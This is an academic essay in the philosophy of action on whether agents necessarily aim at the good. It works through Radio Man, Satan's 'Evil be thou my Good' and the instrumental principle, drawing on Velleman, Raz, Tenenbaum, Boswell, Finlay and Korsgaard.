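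Esterhazy develops High Brow, his version of the guise of the good, using a puzzle from the American philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a made-up operation that gives the same results as addition for smaller numbers and 5 otherwise. All her earlier sums fit both hypotheses. Being disposed to answer 125 isn't enough to make addition what she means, because a disposition determines only what she will say, while what she means is supposed to determine what she ought to say. People can also be disposed to make mistakes in arithmetic. Esterhazy thinks that dispositional theories of desire fail in the same way. He replaces desire with what he calls a practical commitment, a state governed by rules, which a person can live up to or not.

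Even if Esterhazy is right about all this, High Brow is only the weakest of the three readings of "agents aim at the good". It would still allow a Radio Man who loved glowing dials to spend the rest of his life turning on radios.

### Ways to defend low-brow desires

A Humean can try to show that ordinary desires have some feature, other than an evaluation, that Radio Man's state lacks. One candidate comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He describes a drug addict who keeps wanting to take the drug but also wants not to act on this desire. When the addict gives in, he acts, in a sense, despite himself. Frankfurt says that to act freely, a person must have a second-order volition, which is a desire about which of his desires should move him. He calls someone who has none a wanton. The Humean could say that only desires backed by a second-order volition give reasons, and that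 Radio Man is a wanton about turning on radios.

Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just another desire. Suppose Radio Man is also disposed to protect his habit, so that he avoids any therapist who might cure it, and he sees no more good in protecting the habit than in turning on radios. It isn't clear why the second disposition should give the first any authority. If the second needs backing from a third, the third will need backing from a fourth, and nobody has infinitely many desires. Frankfurt answers that a person can stop the series by identifying decisively with a desire, and this commitment then "resounds" through all the higher levels. But then, Watson points out, it is the commitment that gives the desire its authority, and a person could just as well commit himself directly to a course of action. He concludes that an action is fully someone's own because he values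 it, and that valuing is not just having another desire.

Watson's regress argument succeeds against the hierarchy of desires, but it is less clear that it leads to High Brow, as Esterhazy thinks. Someone who can't choose between two football teams may toss a coin and then support the winner of the toss loyally for forty years. She has committed herself, but she needn't have thought her team was better, or seen much good in supporting either. Esterhazy's practical commitments face the same difficulty, since being able to keep or break a commitment doesn't obviously require seeing good in its object.

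The Humean could instead count only desires that pass certain tests. These tests must be formal, because testing whether the object was worth wanting would bring evaluation back in. Esterhazy considers three tests and takes the last two from the philosopher David Gauthier.

The first test rules out desires that rest on factual mistakes. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink what is in a bottle because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. We can say that he doesn't really want to drink the petrol. But Radio Man has made no such mistake, since his desire to turn on radios doesn't depend on what he expects to get from doing so.

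The next test is coherence. A child who prefers bananas to apples, cherries to bananas and apples to cherries fails it, because his preferences form a circle and he can't choose the fruit he likes best. Radio Man passes this test too. He can prefer turning radios on to leaving them off and still rank everything else consistently.

Stability under reflection looks more promising. Gauthier describes a young woman who accepts a marriage proposal when pressed for an answer, thinks it over, and realises that her firm preference is to say no. He says that her acceptance showed a tentative preference, and that only firm, considered preferences reveal her values. Perhaps Radio Man would also lose interest if he thought about what he was doing.

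But perhaps he wouldn't. Esterhazy also notes that people often act on the spur of the moment for good reasons, so reflection can't be a general requirement. He adds that reflection helps the young woman because it gets her to ask what a good life would be for her. If so, the test works only because it involves an evaluation. That is disputable, since she might simply picture forty years with this man and notice that she no longer wants to marry him, without reaching any verdict about a good life. But a Humean who describes reflection this way has to accept that Radio Man could picture a lifetime of switching on radios, find his disposition as strong as ever, and so pass the test.

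Railton would probably say Esterhazy has left too much out. Railton thinks the desire of the girl who sulks in the car can justify what she does, because she treats the beach as an end, while her brother's desire can't justify what he does. Esterhazy replies that reasoning about means can pass significance from an end to the means, but it can't give significance to an end that had none. The radio example supports him. Radio Man can plan a route past as many parked cars as possible, but this doesn't make switching on the first stereo any more sensible.

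A bolder Humean will accept that Radio Man has a reason but insist that it is very weak. Smithies and Weiss defend a similar reply about Donald Davidson's man who feels a yen to drink a can of paint. They think that, strictly speaking, he has a reason to drink it, and that people naturally say he has none because his reason is far too weak to act on, given how sick the paint would make him. The Humean can say the same about the radios, and add that our intuitions are unreliable when reasons are so slight.

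Smithies and Weiss won't extend the reply to Radio Man, because he feels no yen. They argue that someone has a reason only if it would be rational for him to believe, on reflection, that he has it. They mean reasons that make an action rational given what the agent knows, so they allow that facts he has no way of knowing can also count in favour of an action. When Radio Man reflects, he finds nothing to be said for turning on radios. He can learn of his disposition only by watching himself, and the fact that he keeps turning radios on doesn't count in favour of doing so. A determined Humean will deny this last step, which is very close to the point in dispute. She may also doubt that a reason must be available on reflection, since people sometimes discover from their own behaviour that they have wanted to leave a job for years, and it seems odd to say that this want gave them no reason until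 they noticed it.

The Humean can keep Sufficiency by saying that Radio Man has a weak reason, but this raises two other problems. First, Quinn stipulated that turning on the radio might have no downside. If Radio Man has a weak reason to do it and none against, then he ought to do it, which is much harder to believe than that he has a weak reason. Second, the Humean has to explain what makes the reason weak. If a reason is as strong as the desire behind it, then a Radio Man with an overpowering disposition has an overpowering reason. If something else determines the reason's strength, she has to say what it is.

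### Acting without a reason

She could also give up Sufficiency and keep her theory of action. Quinn's example is about whether Radio Man has a reason to turn on the radio, and she can agree that he has none and still hold that he turns it on intentionally.

Philosophers usually separate motivating reasons, which explain what someone does, from normative reasons, which count in favour of doing it. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a Humean theory of motivation, on which action requires only a desire and a suitable belief about means. He insists that the theory should not depend on any normative facts. The Humean theory of reasons says that an agent has a reason only if some psychological state of hers, such as a desire, explains it. Schroeder, in *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, notes that people commonly think the theory of motivation supports the theory of reasons,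 but he offers an argument for the theory of reasons that doesn't depend on the theory of motivation. A person could accept either theory and reject the other. Smith, for example, explains actions by the agent's actual desires and beliefs, but ties her reasons to what an ideally rational version of her would want.

The case gets different answers depending on which of these claims one accepts:

| View | Does he turn on radios intentionally? | Does he want to? | Does he have a reason to? |
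| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-brow, with Sufficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps a very weak one |
| Low-brow, without Sufficiency | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smithies and Weiss | Yes | No | No |
| Esterhazy | No | No | No |

Smithies and Weiss think that giving reasons is part of what makes a state a desire, so they deny that Radio Man wants to turn on radios. But one can deny this without appealing to reasons or goodness. On Sinhababu's account, a desire necessarily causes pleasure when a person vividly imagines getting what he wants, or comes to think it more likely. If Radio Man feels no such pleasure, his state isn't a desire. And since Sinhababu thinks that all action requires desire, he would have to say that Radio Man isn't acting, or that Quinn has described something impossible.

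Esterhazy would resist separating the two questions. He thinks that to explain an intentional action is to show the light in which the agent saw it, and that citing a disposition explains the action only causally. On this view, a person who sees no point in what he does is not acting intentionally. But suppose the man who wants a saucer of mud fetches a saucer and a spoon, goes out to the flower bed, finds the ground frozen and comes back for a kettle. Anyone watching can explain each step by what he wants and how he thinks he can get it. His end is still baffling, and Anscombe was right that we would want to ask him about it, but it seems too strong to conclude that he has no end or that nothing he did in the garden was intentional.

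The low-brow claim that agents as such pursue what they want can therefore survive Radio Man, even if Sufficiency doesn't. But a constitutivist who gives up Sufficiency can no longer argue that anyone who wants anything already has some reason to act. She is left with only the instrumental principle. If Radio Man sees a silent radio on a high shelf and believes he needs a ladder to reach it, he can satisfy that principle by fetching the ladder or by forgetting about the radio, and his wanting to turn it on gives him no reason to prefer the ladder.

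## The agent who wants what is bad

Radio Man sees nothing good in turning on radios, but he sees nothing bad in it either. Some people seem to go further and want a thing because it is bad. Augustine insists in the *Confessions* that he once stole some pears with no motive except the wickedness of stealing them. If people can act like this, the guise of the good is false, and a high-brow constitutivist loses her easiest argument that every agent aims at the Good.

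### Despair and ill will

Michael Stocker's 1979 paper *Desiring the Bad* did much to start the modern dispute. Stocker complained that philosophers overwhelmingly assumed "the good and only the good attracts", and he cited familiar moods as counterexamples. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, gives the examples of perversity, depression and accidie, a listlessness in which nothing seems worth the effort.

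Not all of these moods count against the guise of the good, the claim that people want only what they judge good. A depressed woman may think it would be good to ring her friends and feel no inclination to do it, but that refutes the converse claim, that people want whatever they judge good. To count against the guise of the good, a mood has to draw someone toward something, as despair and ill will can. Suppose a man loses a promotion to a colleague and now wants her first big presentation to go wrong. He doesn't think this would be good for her, for the firm or for his own career.

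A defender can answer that he would enjoy watching her fail, and that enjoyment is a good. But he would enjoy it mainly because he already wants her to fail, so the enjoyment doesn't explain why he wants it. The answer fits even less well with Gary Watson's example of a squash player who is losing badly and feels an urge to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player may see no value in doing this and expect to be horrified a second later.

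### What desire does with its content

Velleman's paper *The Guise of the Good*, the source of his complaint about "square" agents, tries to explain how an agent can want what is bad. It begins with two stories about a man who looks at his watch. In one, he wants to know the time and believes that looking will tell him, and these two states move him to look. In the other, he has a reason to look, and his grasp of it guides him much as grasping premises guides someone to a conclusion. Velleman points out that the stories don't obviously match. The propositions "I know the time" and "looking at my watch will tell me the time" don't count in favor of anything by themselves. If the man were averse to knowing the time, the same two propositions would lead him to ignore his watch.

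Donald Davidson made the stories match by treating desires as evaluations. His example is a cook who adds sage to a stew to improve its taste. If her desire amounts to the premise that improving the taste is desirable, then that premise and her belief that sage will improve the taste together support adding sage. Velleman objects that young children want things long before they have the concept of something being worth wanting. Davidson sometimes makes the weaker claim that an evaluation is the natural way to express a desire. But then the cook could have the desire without grasping the evaluation, so nothing she had in mind would justify adding the sage.

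Another version puts goodness in the attitude instead of its content. One girl believes that it will snow tomorrow, and her brother wants it to snow tomorrow. The content is the same, but she regards it as true, while he regards it as something to be made true. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, and some of them describe the boy's attitude as regarding the snow as good. He doesn't need the concept "good" for this, just as his sister doesn't need a further belief that her belief is true. (If she did, she would need another belief about that one, and so on without end.)

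Velleman accepts this way of talking but denies that it makes desire a judgement of value. He thinks one belief can support another because belief, unlike assumption or fantasy, aims to get the truth right. If the girl believes that it will snow and that her school closes whenever it snows, she has grounds for believing that the school will close, but merely fantasising about both would give her no grounds for anything. Similarly, the boy's desire would be a judgement about the snow only if, in regarding it as something to be brought about, he were trying to get right whether it really should be.

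Velleman finds no sign that desires work like this. He treats wishing, hoping and desiring as different ways of approving a prospect. A woman can wish she had been born in another century, although she knows this is impossible. She can also hope that her son's plane has landed when it already seems to have landed. Velleman thinks she can't desire either, because people desire only what seems to be a possible future outcome. He concludes that desire aims at the attainable. An attitude with this aim must respond to evidence about what can still happen, but it need not respond to evidence about what is worth having.

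He illustrates this with shopping lists. Anscombe had compared the difference between belief and desire to that between an inventory of what is on the shelves and a list of what to buy. Velleman adds that someone may write a shopping list to make a lottery ticket more exciting. It is still a list of things to buy, but it gives her no grounds for buying them, because she didn't compile it to record what she needs. Desires are like this list, he says, and have the same power to justify an action as a fantasy has, "none at all". (He allows that the fact that someone has a desire may give her a reason. His point is that the desire can move her without her having noticed that fact.)

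Velleman offers the claim about attainability only as a hypothesis, and some cases are awkward for it. A widow seems to want her husband back, and calling this a wish looks like mere relabelling. But the argument depends more on the claim that desires don't aim to get value right, which is also open to question. If a woman wants to rent a flat and learns that the landlord is a crook, she will probably stop wanting it, much as she would drop a belief she learned was false. Velleman can reply that she stops because she doesn't want to be cheated. He can also point out that desires often survive a person's conviction that their objects are worthless, as the squash player's does, while beliefs seldom survive the conviction that they are false.

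If desire does not aim at the good, perverse desires are easy to explain. Nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", because the thought implies its own falsity, though anyone can assume it for the sake of argument. If desire aimed at the good as belief aims at truth, it would be equally impossible to want something under the description "not worth wanting". Velleman thinks people do want things under such descriptions, but he needs only the claim that the concept of desire allows it. Even if human psychology prevented perverse desires, that would be a fact about human beings, not about agents in general.

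Velleman thinks that a theory on which all agents pursue value describes only one kind of agent, because agency is a more general capacity. Silly, disaffected and satanic people also form plans, choose means and act for reasons. Raz (2008), in *On the Guise of the Good*, replies that the thesis that agents pursue what they see as good fits Hitler and religious fanatics more easily than it fits the local grocer. This fairly answers the charge that the thesis makes everyone bland, since fanatics usually believe in the value of what they are doing, but it doesn't help with someone who acts while convinced that his action has no value.

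### Smashing crockery for a reason

A defender could concede all this about desire and still hold that whenever people act for a reason, the reason presents the action as good. Velleman answers with a case based partly on Stocker's. After a terrible disappointment, a man has given up on every worthwhile project. He keeps the shades drawn, refuses invitations and smashes some crockery. Velleman thinks the man's reason for smashing it is that doing so is worthless. He isn't trying to feel better, since that strikes him as ridiculous too. If smashing plates seemed good, even good for someone in despair, he would avoid it. His behaviour makes sense in light of his despair, and he can care about doing what makes sense without caring about the good.

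The weak point in this example is the idea of making sense. If the man would refuse to do anything that had something to be said for it, he should also refuse to smash plates once he sees that doing so makes sense. If he is willing to do what makes sense, he does see something to be said for it, and a defender may count that as a good. Raz uses "good" broadly enough to include this, and says that other philosophers who discuss the thesis also use a broader concept than the ordinary one. He gives the example of a miner who votes on principle against closing the pit, though he has no hope of keeping it open. The miner may deny that his vote does any good, but Raz counts his belief that a sound principle requires it as a belief that it has value. If the man sees good in smashing plates only in this sense, Velleman has little reason to deny that he sees it.

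### What Satan sees in evil

In Book IV of *Paradise Lost*, Satan, having lost his war against God, exclaims, "Evil be thou my Good." Velleman thinks Satan is resolving to pursue evil while still judging it to be evil. If Satan came to think that evil was really good, he would be well-intentioned but foolish.

Anscombe had read the line differently. She thinks we can ask Satan what the good of evil is, and that he can answer that goodness is impotent and slavish, and that by rejecting it he keeps his will free. Velleman complains that this makes for "a rather sappy Satan", who wants liberty and glory and takes up evil only as a means to them.

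Milton's text supports Anscombe's reading. Satan immediately adds, "by thee at least / Divided empire with Heaven's King I hold." He has lost heaven, and evil gives him a kingdom of his own. Velleman is too quick to call such a Satan well-intentioned. A burglar sees some good in owning other people's silver, but we would not call his intentions good for that reason.

But Anscombe's reply shows only that Milton's Satan sees some good in what he does, not that every possible devil must. We can imagine a different Satan who wants evil done and says nothing about freedom or empire. She would find him as baffling as the man who wants a saucer of mud, but if that man has an end when he goes back for a kettle to thaw the flower bed, this Satan has one too.

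In *The Guise of the Bad*, Raz (2016) considers a devil of this purer kind. He distinguishes being moved by what makes an action bad from taking its badness as a reason to do it. A cruel person may be moved in the first way without thinking about reasons. Raz thinks people who seem to take badness as a reason usually have another motive. They may enjoy harming the person the action is bad for, or want to shock people who think it bad.

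A harder case for Raz is the "Luciferian" agent, who wants to defy the limits of thought itself. He knows that badness is no reason to do anything, and he tries to turn it into one by acting on it. Raz considers two accounts of him. Perhaps he really does come to believe, irrationally, that the badness of the action is a reason for it, in which case the guise of the good has an exception. Or perhaps he is deceiving himself, like someone who wants revenge for an accident and persuades himself that the other person meant to hurt him. In that case his motive produces the action, and his belief that he has a reason only hides this from him.

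Raz thinks the second account leaves the thesis intact, but it weakens it considerably. He formulates the thesis as the claim that people act intentionally because they believe there is some good in what they do. If a motive can produce an intentional action while the belief merely disguises the motive, then the motive explains what Satan does, and the low-brow view allows the same explanation.

### A temptation he could have resisted

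Tenenbaum defends the thesis without claiming that Satan believes evil is good. He holds that a desire is an appearance of the good. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. Similarly, it can look good to the squash player to hit his opponent, even though he knows there is no good in it. This view also lets Tenenbaum say that infants and animals have desires, since a thing can appear good to a creature that lacks the concept "good".

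The account works well for urges that people resist. But Satan acts on his, so Tenenbaum also needs an account of intentional action. He holds that intending something is a way of taking it to be good, without necessarily believing that it is good. A student who thinks it best to study but watches a whole season of television instead is like someone who draws a conclusion from evidence he knows to be discredited. The student acts on an appearance he has reason to reject, while still believing that he ought to be studying. In the same way, Satan can believe that evil is bad and still take it to be good by pursuing it.

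This makes Satan irrational, which seems wrong for a character who has thought about his situation and resolved what to do. It also reduces the difference between Tenenbaum and his critics. Velleman already agrees that anyone who desires something regards it as to be brought about, and he doesn't mind if someone calls that regarding it as good. If the only sign that Satan takes evil to be good is that he pursues it, the two sides may be describing the same state. Orsi's *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good* reports that Williams insisted that thinking a thing good is an "extra step" beyond wanting or pursuing it. Tenenbaum has to show that everyone who acts takes that step.

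Tenenbaum also challenges the example itself. Satan shows no interest in foul-tasting food, badly played music or boring activities, although all of these are bad. If badness as such attracted him, Tenenbaum argues, they should attract him at least a little. This suggests that Satan wants what is morally bad and sees something good in it. That is a good argument against a Satan who loves badness in general, but an agent could be drawn to only some bad things, just as people are drawn to only some good ones. Plenty of people agree that opera is good and feel no pull toward it, and defenders of the guise of the good don't conclude that these people care about something other than the good.

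### A standard that Satan fails to meet

Goodness could also be the standard of correctness for desire, whether or not people see what they want as good. *Aiming at the Good* (Saemi 2015) defends a version of this view in which practical attitudes have a purpose. Saemi argues that this version can include animals and also allow people to knowingly do what is bad. A cat that keeps trying to eat string has an incorrect desire, even if it has no idea what is nutritious.

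Satan poses no problem for this reply. He can be as clear-headed as Milton makes him, know that evil is evil and want it for that reason, but his desires are still incorrect. This version is also the most useful to a constitutivist, because it provides grounds for criticising him. Velleman proposes instead that action aims at conscious control, and Satan may be in perfect control of himself. Tenenbaum thinks the guise of the good has an advantage over this proposal because it explains why acting for bad reasons is a failure.

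But a defender has to say where the standard comes from. On Velleman's account, truth is the standard for belief because our cognitive mechanisms have the function of tracking it. If evolution gave desire a function, that function presumably had more to do with food, safety and offspring than with the good. An Aristotelian can appeal instead to the nature of the creature. Hunting mice is good for a cat because that is how cats live, and Boyle and Lavin (2010), in *Goodness and Desire*, think that a rational agent's capacity to act is likewise a capacity to pursue its good, but guided by its own idea of that good. This gives human beings a standard if they have a nature of the required kind, but it is less clear what standard it gives a fallen angel, whose nature might be to rebel.

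Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, also denies that a mere standard amounts to the guise of the good. On the traditional thesis, the good guides agents because they have some awareness of it. Without that awareness, it could guide them only blindly, and Boswell thinks that acting for a reason requires more than that. Saemi's Satan therefore escapes refutation partly because the claim about him is no longer that he sees evil as good, but that he ought not to want it.

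### Boswell's dilemma

Boswell mainly argues against the view, held by Tenenbaum, that goodness belongs to the attitude of desire. He begins with a man, Dave, who was walking down a street one night when he suddenly thought he should kneel in front of an approaching car. This seemed to make perfect sense to him, so he knelt. The car stopped just in time, and when the driver demanded an explanation, Dave had none. Twenty-five years later, he still didn't understand why he had done it.

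Kneeling had appeared to Dave as the thing to do, yet he couldn't see any point in it. Boswell concludes that a bare appearance of goodness doesn't make an action intelligible to the agent, who has to see some particular kind of good in it, such as pleasure, safety or honour. Kieran Setiya had made a similar point with a woman who drinks coffee because she loves Sophocles. Knowing that she considers this a reason doesn't help us understand her, but if we learn that she means to honour him, we can at least see what she is after, however odd her idea of honour.

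This is a problem for anyone who builds goodness into the attitude, because the attitude is the same in every desire, but there are many kinds of good. Boswell considers two ways a defender could specify the kind. She could say that a desire for a cake presents it as tasty. But tastiness is a property of the cake, so it is part of what the desire represents, which puts goodness back in the content. Or she could say that people desire in different manners. In Tenenbaum's example, Sue enviously wants to throw stones at another woman's boat. But Sue may not know that she is envious, and then her envy can't make throwing stones intelligible to her.

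Boswell advises defenders to put goodness back in the content, as Davidson did. He hopes to avoid the objection about children and animals by allowing that they can represent goods without having concepts of them. But this makes Satan harder to explain. On Tenenbaum's view, Satan could believe that evil is thoroughly bad, because taking it to be good was only a matter of attitude. If Satan must instead represent a particular good, evil must at least seem to him to offer one, such as freedom or glory. The defender then has to fall back on Anscombe's reply, which doesn't cover a devil who sees nothing good in evil.

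Someone who prefers Tenenbaum's view could reject the demand by saying that an ordinary description, such as "it tastes of strawberries", supplies the detail and the attitude supplies the goodness. But she would then have to explain why such a description works for strawberries but not for another of Boswell's examples, a person who paints one shoe to make it slightly heavier than the other. A natural explanation is that only the strawberry description mentions a recognisable good, which is Boswell's own answer.

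### How much the thesis still rules out

Raz discusses a grown man in the bath who announces that he is a fish and slaps the water with his palm. Asked why, the man says that this is what fish do, and he is puzzled by the suggestion that there was anything valuable about it. Raz is prepared to say that the man believed there was something valuable about it, even if the only evidence is that he slapped the water intentionally. Raz compares this to inferring that someone who believes his brother is a bachelor also believes his brother is unmarried.

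The inference is legitimate if the guise of the good has already been established as a conceptual truth, as Raz thinks it can be. He argues that people act intentionally because of what they believe about the action, so they approve of it, and that approving of something means thinking it has value. Velleman would reject the last step, because he thinks people can approve of something without judging it to be good. Until that dispute is settled, the fish example can't count in Raz's favour.

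It also becomes hard to say what action would count against Tenenbaum's view. He answers the general charge of triviality by denying that "good" must mean either some specific thing, such as pleasure, or merely whatever people pursue. He cites Philip Clark, who thinks the idea of a good life has enough meaning of its own to avoid both. That may well be true, and it would let us say that Satan has lived badly, but we still couldn't use it to predict what he will do.

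Suppose the angels guarding Eden want to predict what Satan will do. If they assume that every agent avoids what he believes to be evil, their prediction will be definite but wrong. If they allow that he may see evil as a kind of freedom, pursue something that seems good to him though he believes it isn't, or deceive himself about his reasons, they can explain anything he does, but only after he has done it. To predict that he will go after Eve, they need to know that he hates God, can't win another war in heaven and thinks he can hurt God by corrupting human beings.

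## The person who wants an end and refuses the means

The angels' prediction also assumes that Satan will do what he thinks it takes to hurt God. If he wanted revenge, knew how to get it and stayed in hell anyway, they couldn't predict anything from his hatred. Similarly, a student named Nora intends to pass her anatomy exam on Friday and believes she can't pass without studying, but she doesn't intend to study.

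In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) imagines talking to a woman who has resolved to buy a car. She knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but she says she has no intention of ever making one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not the car is worth buying. The same is true of Nora, and would be even if the exam were a waste of time. Nora's case therefore tests how much a constitutivist can get from the low-brow premise, which is only about what agents want and how they think they can get it.

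### Two forms of the instrumental principle

We can apply the instrumental principle to Nora in a narrow or a wide form:

- Narrow form: if Nora intends to pass and believes that studying is necessary, then rationality requires her to intend to study.
- Wide form: rationality requires that, if Nora intends to pass and believes that studying is necessary, she intends to study.

On the narrow form, Nora can comply only by intending to study. The wide form rules out a combination of attitudes, so she can also comply by giving up the exam or by ceasing to believe that she has to study.

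The narrow form has implausible results when the means are terrible. Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, describes a man who intends to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary and finds that he could get one only by stealing it. The narrow form requires him to steal the ring. The wide form allows him to give up on the ring, which is the sensible thing to do. But the wide form can also seem too permissive, since Nora would satisfy it if she talked herself into believing that nobody needs to study anatomy. Its defenders can answer that she would then be ignoring her evidence, which is a different kind of fault.

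The British philosopher John Broome worked out a careful version of the wide form, which *An alternative norm of intention consistency* (Núñez 2020) sets out in full. It concerns a person who intends an end and believes that if a certain means were missing, the end would fail as a result. She also believes that if she didn't intend the means, it would be missing as a result. Rationality requires that if she has this intention and both beliefs at a given time, she intends the means at that time.

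The belief about her own intention is included because some means will come about whether or not you intend them. Suppose you intend to fly to Venice tomorrow and must wake at six to catch the plane. You needn't intend to wake at six if your neighbour's donkey brays at that hour every morning. Waking up isn't an action, but Broome also gives a case, taken from Frances Kamm, in which the means is an action. A doctor intends to relieve a patient's pain and believes that the morphine this requires will kill the patient as a side effect. She also intends to admit someone new, but the hospital has no spare bed, so she can do so only by killing an existing patient. She needn't intend to kill anyone, because she believes that she will kill a patient anyway. Nora has no such excuse, because she knows that she won't learn any anatomy unless she intends to.

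Broome's version of the instrumental principle is about intending an end, and Finlay explains why merely wanting the end isn't enough. Someone may value world peace and believe that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. She can give up hope of peace and still value it, without planning the slaughter. So when low-brow constitutivists say that agents pursue what they want, the instrumental principle applies to their pursuing it, not to their wanting it. If Nora merely thought it would be nice to pass, she could stay on the sofa without being incoherent.

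### The problem of error

On the low-brow view, some readiness to take the means to an end is part of having that end. If Nora says she intends to pass an exam but doesn't know its date, doesn't own the textbook and wouldn't look at the answers if someone left them on her desk, nothing distinguishes her intention from an idle wish. Railton's argument about the person who asks why she should bother with means relies on this point.

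Leffler's *Rationality, Shmationality* (2024) considers a stronger and a weaker version of this kind of view about intentions. On the stronger version, Nora doesn't truly intend to pass unless she also intends to study. On the weaker one, she has to start trying to form the intention to study, but she may not succeed.

The stronger version leads to the problem of error. Suppose we infer people's ends from their conduct, as the simplest dispositional theories of desire suggest. Nora spends the week watching films, so we conclude that this was her end and that she never intended to pass. But we could likewise say that anyone who refuses the means to an apparent end never had that end. Nobody could then violate the instrumental principle, so we couldn't use it to guide or criticize anyone.

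Finlay accepts this conclusion and denies that there is an instrumental norm of reason. He argues that people must be able to violate a genuine command of reason, and that it must be so evidently reasonable that nobody can intelligibly challenge it. He thinks the instrumental principle is beyond such challenge only when we state it in terms of intention, and that people cannot violate it in that form.

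Finlay begins from the idea that to intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about. So if Nora intends to pass, she already intends to do whatever is necessary to pass. It doesn't immediately follow that she intends to study, since people can intend one thing without intending another that they know comes with it. Finlay's example is a man who turns on a light so that he won't step on the kitten. He knows the light will startle the fish, but he doesn't intend to startle them.

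Finlay replies that startling the fish plays no part in how the man expects to find the kitten, whereas the light does. An intention directs a person's thinking toward a target. As long as the man believes he can't see the kitten without the light, his efforts to see the kitten will be efforts to get the light on. Likewise, if Nora believes only studying will get her through the exam, any effort to pass will be an effort to study. Finlay concludes that if she makes no such effort when the time comes, she no longer intends to pass.

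Finlay doesn't think the usual examples of irrationality show someone intending an end while refusing the means. A smoker who resolves to quit and then lights a cigarette can still quit tomorrow, so this cigarette doesn't conflict with his end. If the smoker instead resolves never to smoke again, Finlay says he can't imagine the man smoking later while still intending that. The man may have given up his resolution, or sworn that this cigarette will be the last, or told himself that the deadline hasn't yet passed in the Pacific time zone. Korsgaard's example is a woman who is determined to conquer her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror at the last moment. Finlay thinks that as she walks away, she isn't resolved to ride.

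### An account of wanting that allows mistakes

Raz thinks this argument works only for very simple ends. If there is a glass of water on my desk and I don't reach for it, it's hard to maintain that my end is to drink it now. But most ends show in a person's feelings, plans, habits and actions over a long time. When these signs conflict, the person may still have the end. Raz mentions guilt and inner conflict as signs that someone still has an end she is neglecting.

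Finlay answers that people also feel guilty about things they merely want, or think they ought to have set out to do. He is right about guilt, but Nora's conduct can also be evidence that she has the end. Suppose she has paid the exam fee, is turning down invitations for Friday and has accepted a job that depends on her passing. People don't usually do these things for something they merely wish for. If she still has no intention of studying, it is more natural to say that she intends to pass and is going about it irrationally than that she doesn't intend to pass.

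Finlay could say that Nora intended to pass when she paid the fee and no longer does, but she is turning down invitations now. He also discusses intentions that people have without thinking about them, and he admits that overlooking one can seem to be a real violation. He replies that this may be a lapse of memory, or that saying the person still has the intention may be only a manner of speaking. Neither reply fits Nora, who thinks about the exam every day.

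The problem of error therefore arises only if conduct defines what people want, and the low-brow view can treat conduct as evidence instead. On this account, having an end requires a general disposition to take what one believes to be the means, but a person can fail to act on that disposition even when she knows that a step is necessary. Similarly, a man who resists one piece of evidence may well believe that his brother is innocent, though he wouldn't believe it if no evidence could affect his attitude. Nora would lack the end of passing if she were indifferent to every means, but she is indifferent to only one, so she has the end and is making a mistake.

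A disposition alone doesn't explain why this is a mistake, though. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in tea, but it isn't a mistake when a lump wrapped in plastic stays solid.

In *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) locates Nora's mistake in her beliefs. If she intends to pass, she must believe that she can pass. She also believes that she can pass only if she intends to study, and she knows that she doesn't intend to. These beliefs can't all be true. Raz accepts most of this but doubts that it identifies what is wrong with her. Someone with a false belief about what she can do usually wastes a lot of effort on it, so if that were Nora's only problem, her laziness would help her by preventing the waste.

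Finlay's own account of ordinary criticism is more useful here. He suggests that when we call a footballer irrational for an angry foul that loses his team the match, we are judging the foul by the player's more stable desire to win. We can similarly judge Nora's evening on the sofa by the end she has had all term. A low-brow constitutivist can accept this and add that the end provides a standard because she is pursuing it, just as checkmate provides a standard for anyone playing chess. The standard is modest, because it shows only that Nora is doing badly at something she is trying to do.

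### Korsgaard on why the principle cannot stand alone

Korsgaard thinks this standard is too modest to be a norm. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published in 1997), she observes that most philosophers take the instrumental principle for granted and ask only whether practical reason requires anything more. She asks what makes the principle itself binding. She thinks empiricists who follow Hume can't explain how it could guide anyone, and rationalists, who treat it as a truth that reason discovers, can't explain how such a truth could move anyone to act.

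Korsgaard's argument against the empiricists starts from the problem of error. If Nora's end is just whatever desire moves her to pursue, then on Monday her end is to pass and on Thursday it is to watch a film, and she has taken suitable means to both. To say that she went wrong on Thursday, we need a sense in which passing was still her end when she didn't feel like pursuing it. Korsgaard thinks that willing an end provides this sense because it commits a person to the end on other occasions too. In a passage that Finlay quotes from *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she says that someone who wills an end must will to keep pursuing it even when tempted to stop.

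Korsgaard then connects this commitment with being an agent. If Nora always lets dread or boredom derail her, one desire after another controls what she does, and nothing that happens during the week is her own doing. Korsgaard holds that the principles of the will give the acting self its unity, and so its existence. On this account, Nora makes herself into one agent by acting on principles that hold for Thursday as well as Monday.

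The final step is that the instrumental principle can't do this alone. On Monday Nora wanted to pass, but that is only a fact about Monday, and Korsgaard thinks something must give the end authority over her on Thursday. She concludes that people are required to take the means to their ends only if there are also ends they are required to have. *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* calls the familiar view that the instrumental principle is the only requirement of practical reason "incoherent". If Korsgaard is right, a constitutivist can't stop at the low-brow view, because even its one norm depends on a high-brow norm about ends.

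Finlay objects that old resolutions don't bind us just because we once made them. He supposes that as a child he resolved never to make his own children eat vegetables, and that he never consciously took it back. He still isn't irrational when he now insists that his daughter eat hers. Korsgaard allows that people may change their minds, as long as they don't do so whenever a difficulty comes up. But then Nora would cease to be an agent only if she hardly ever followed through. Finlay compares this to the way people can skip brushing on many evenings without losing their teeth. The unity of the agent might explain why Nora must generally take the means to her ends, but not why she must study for this exam.

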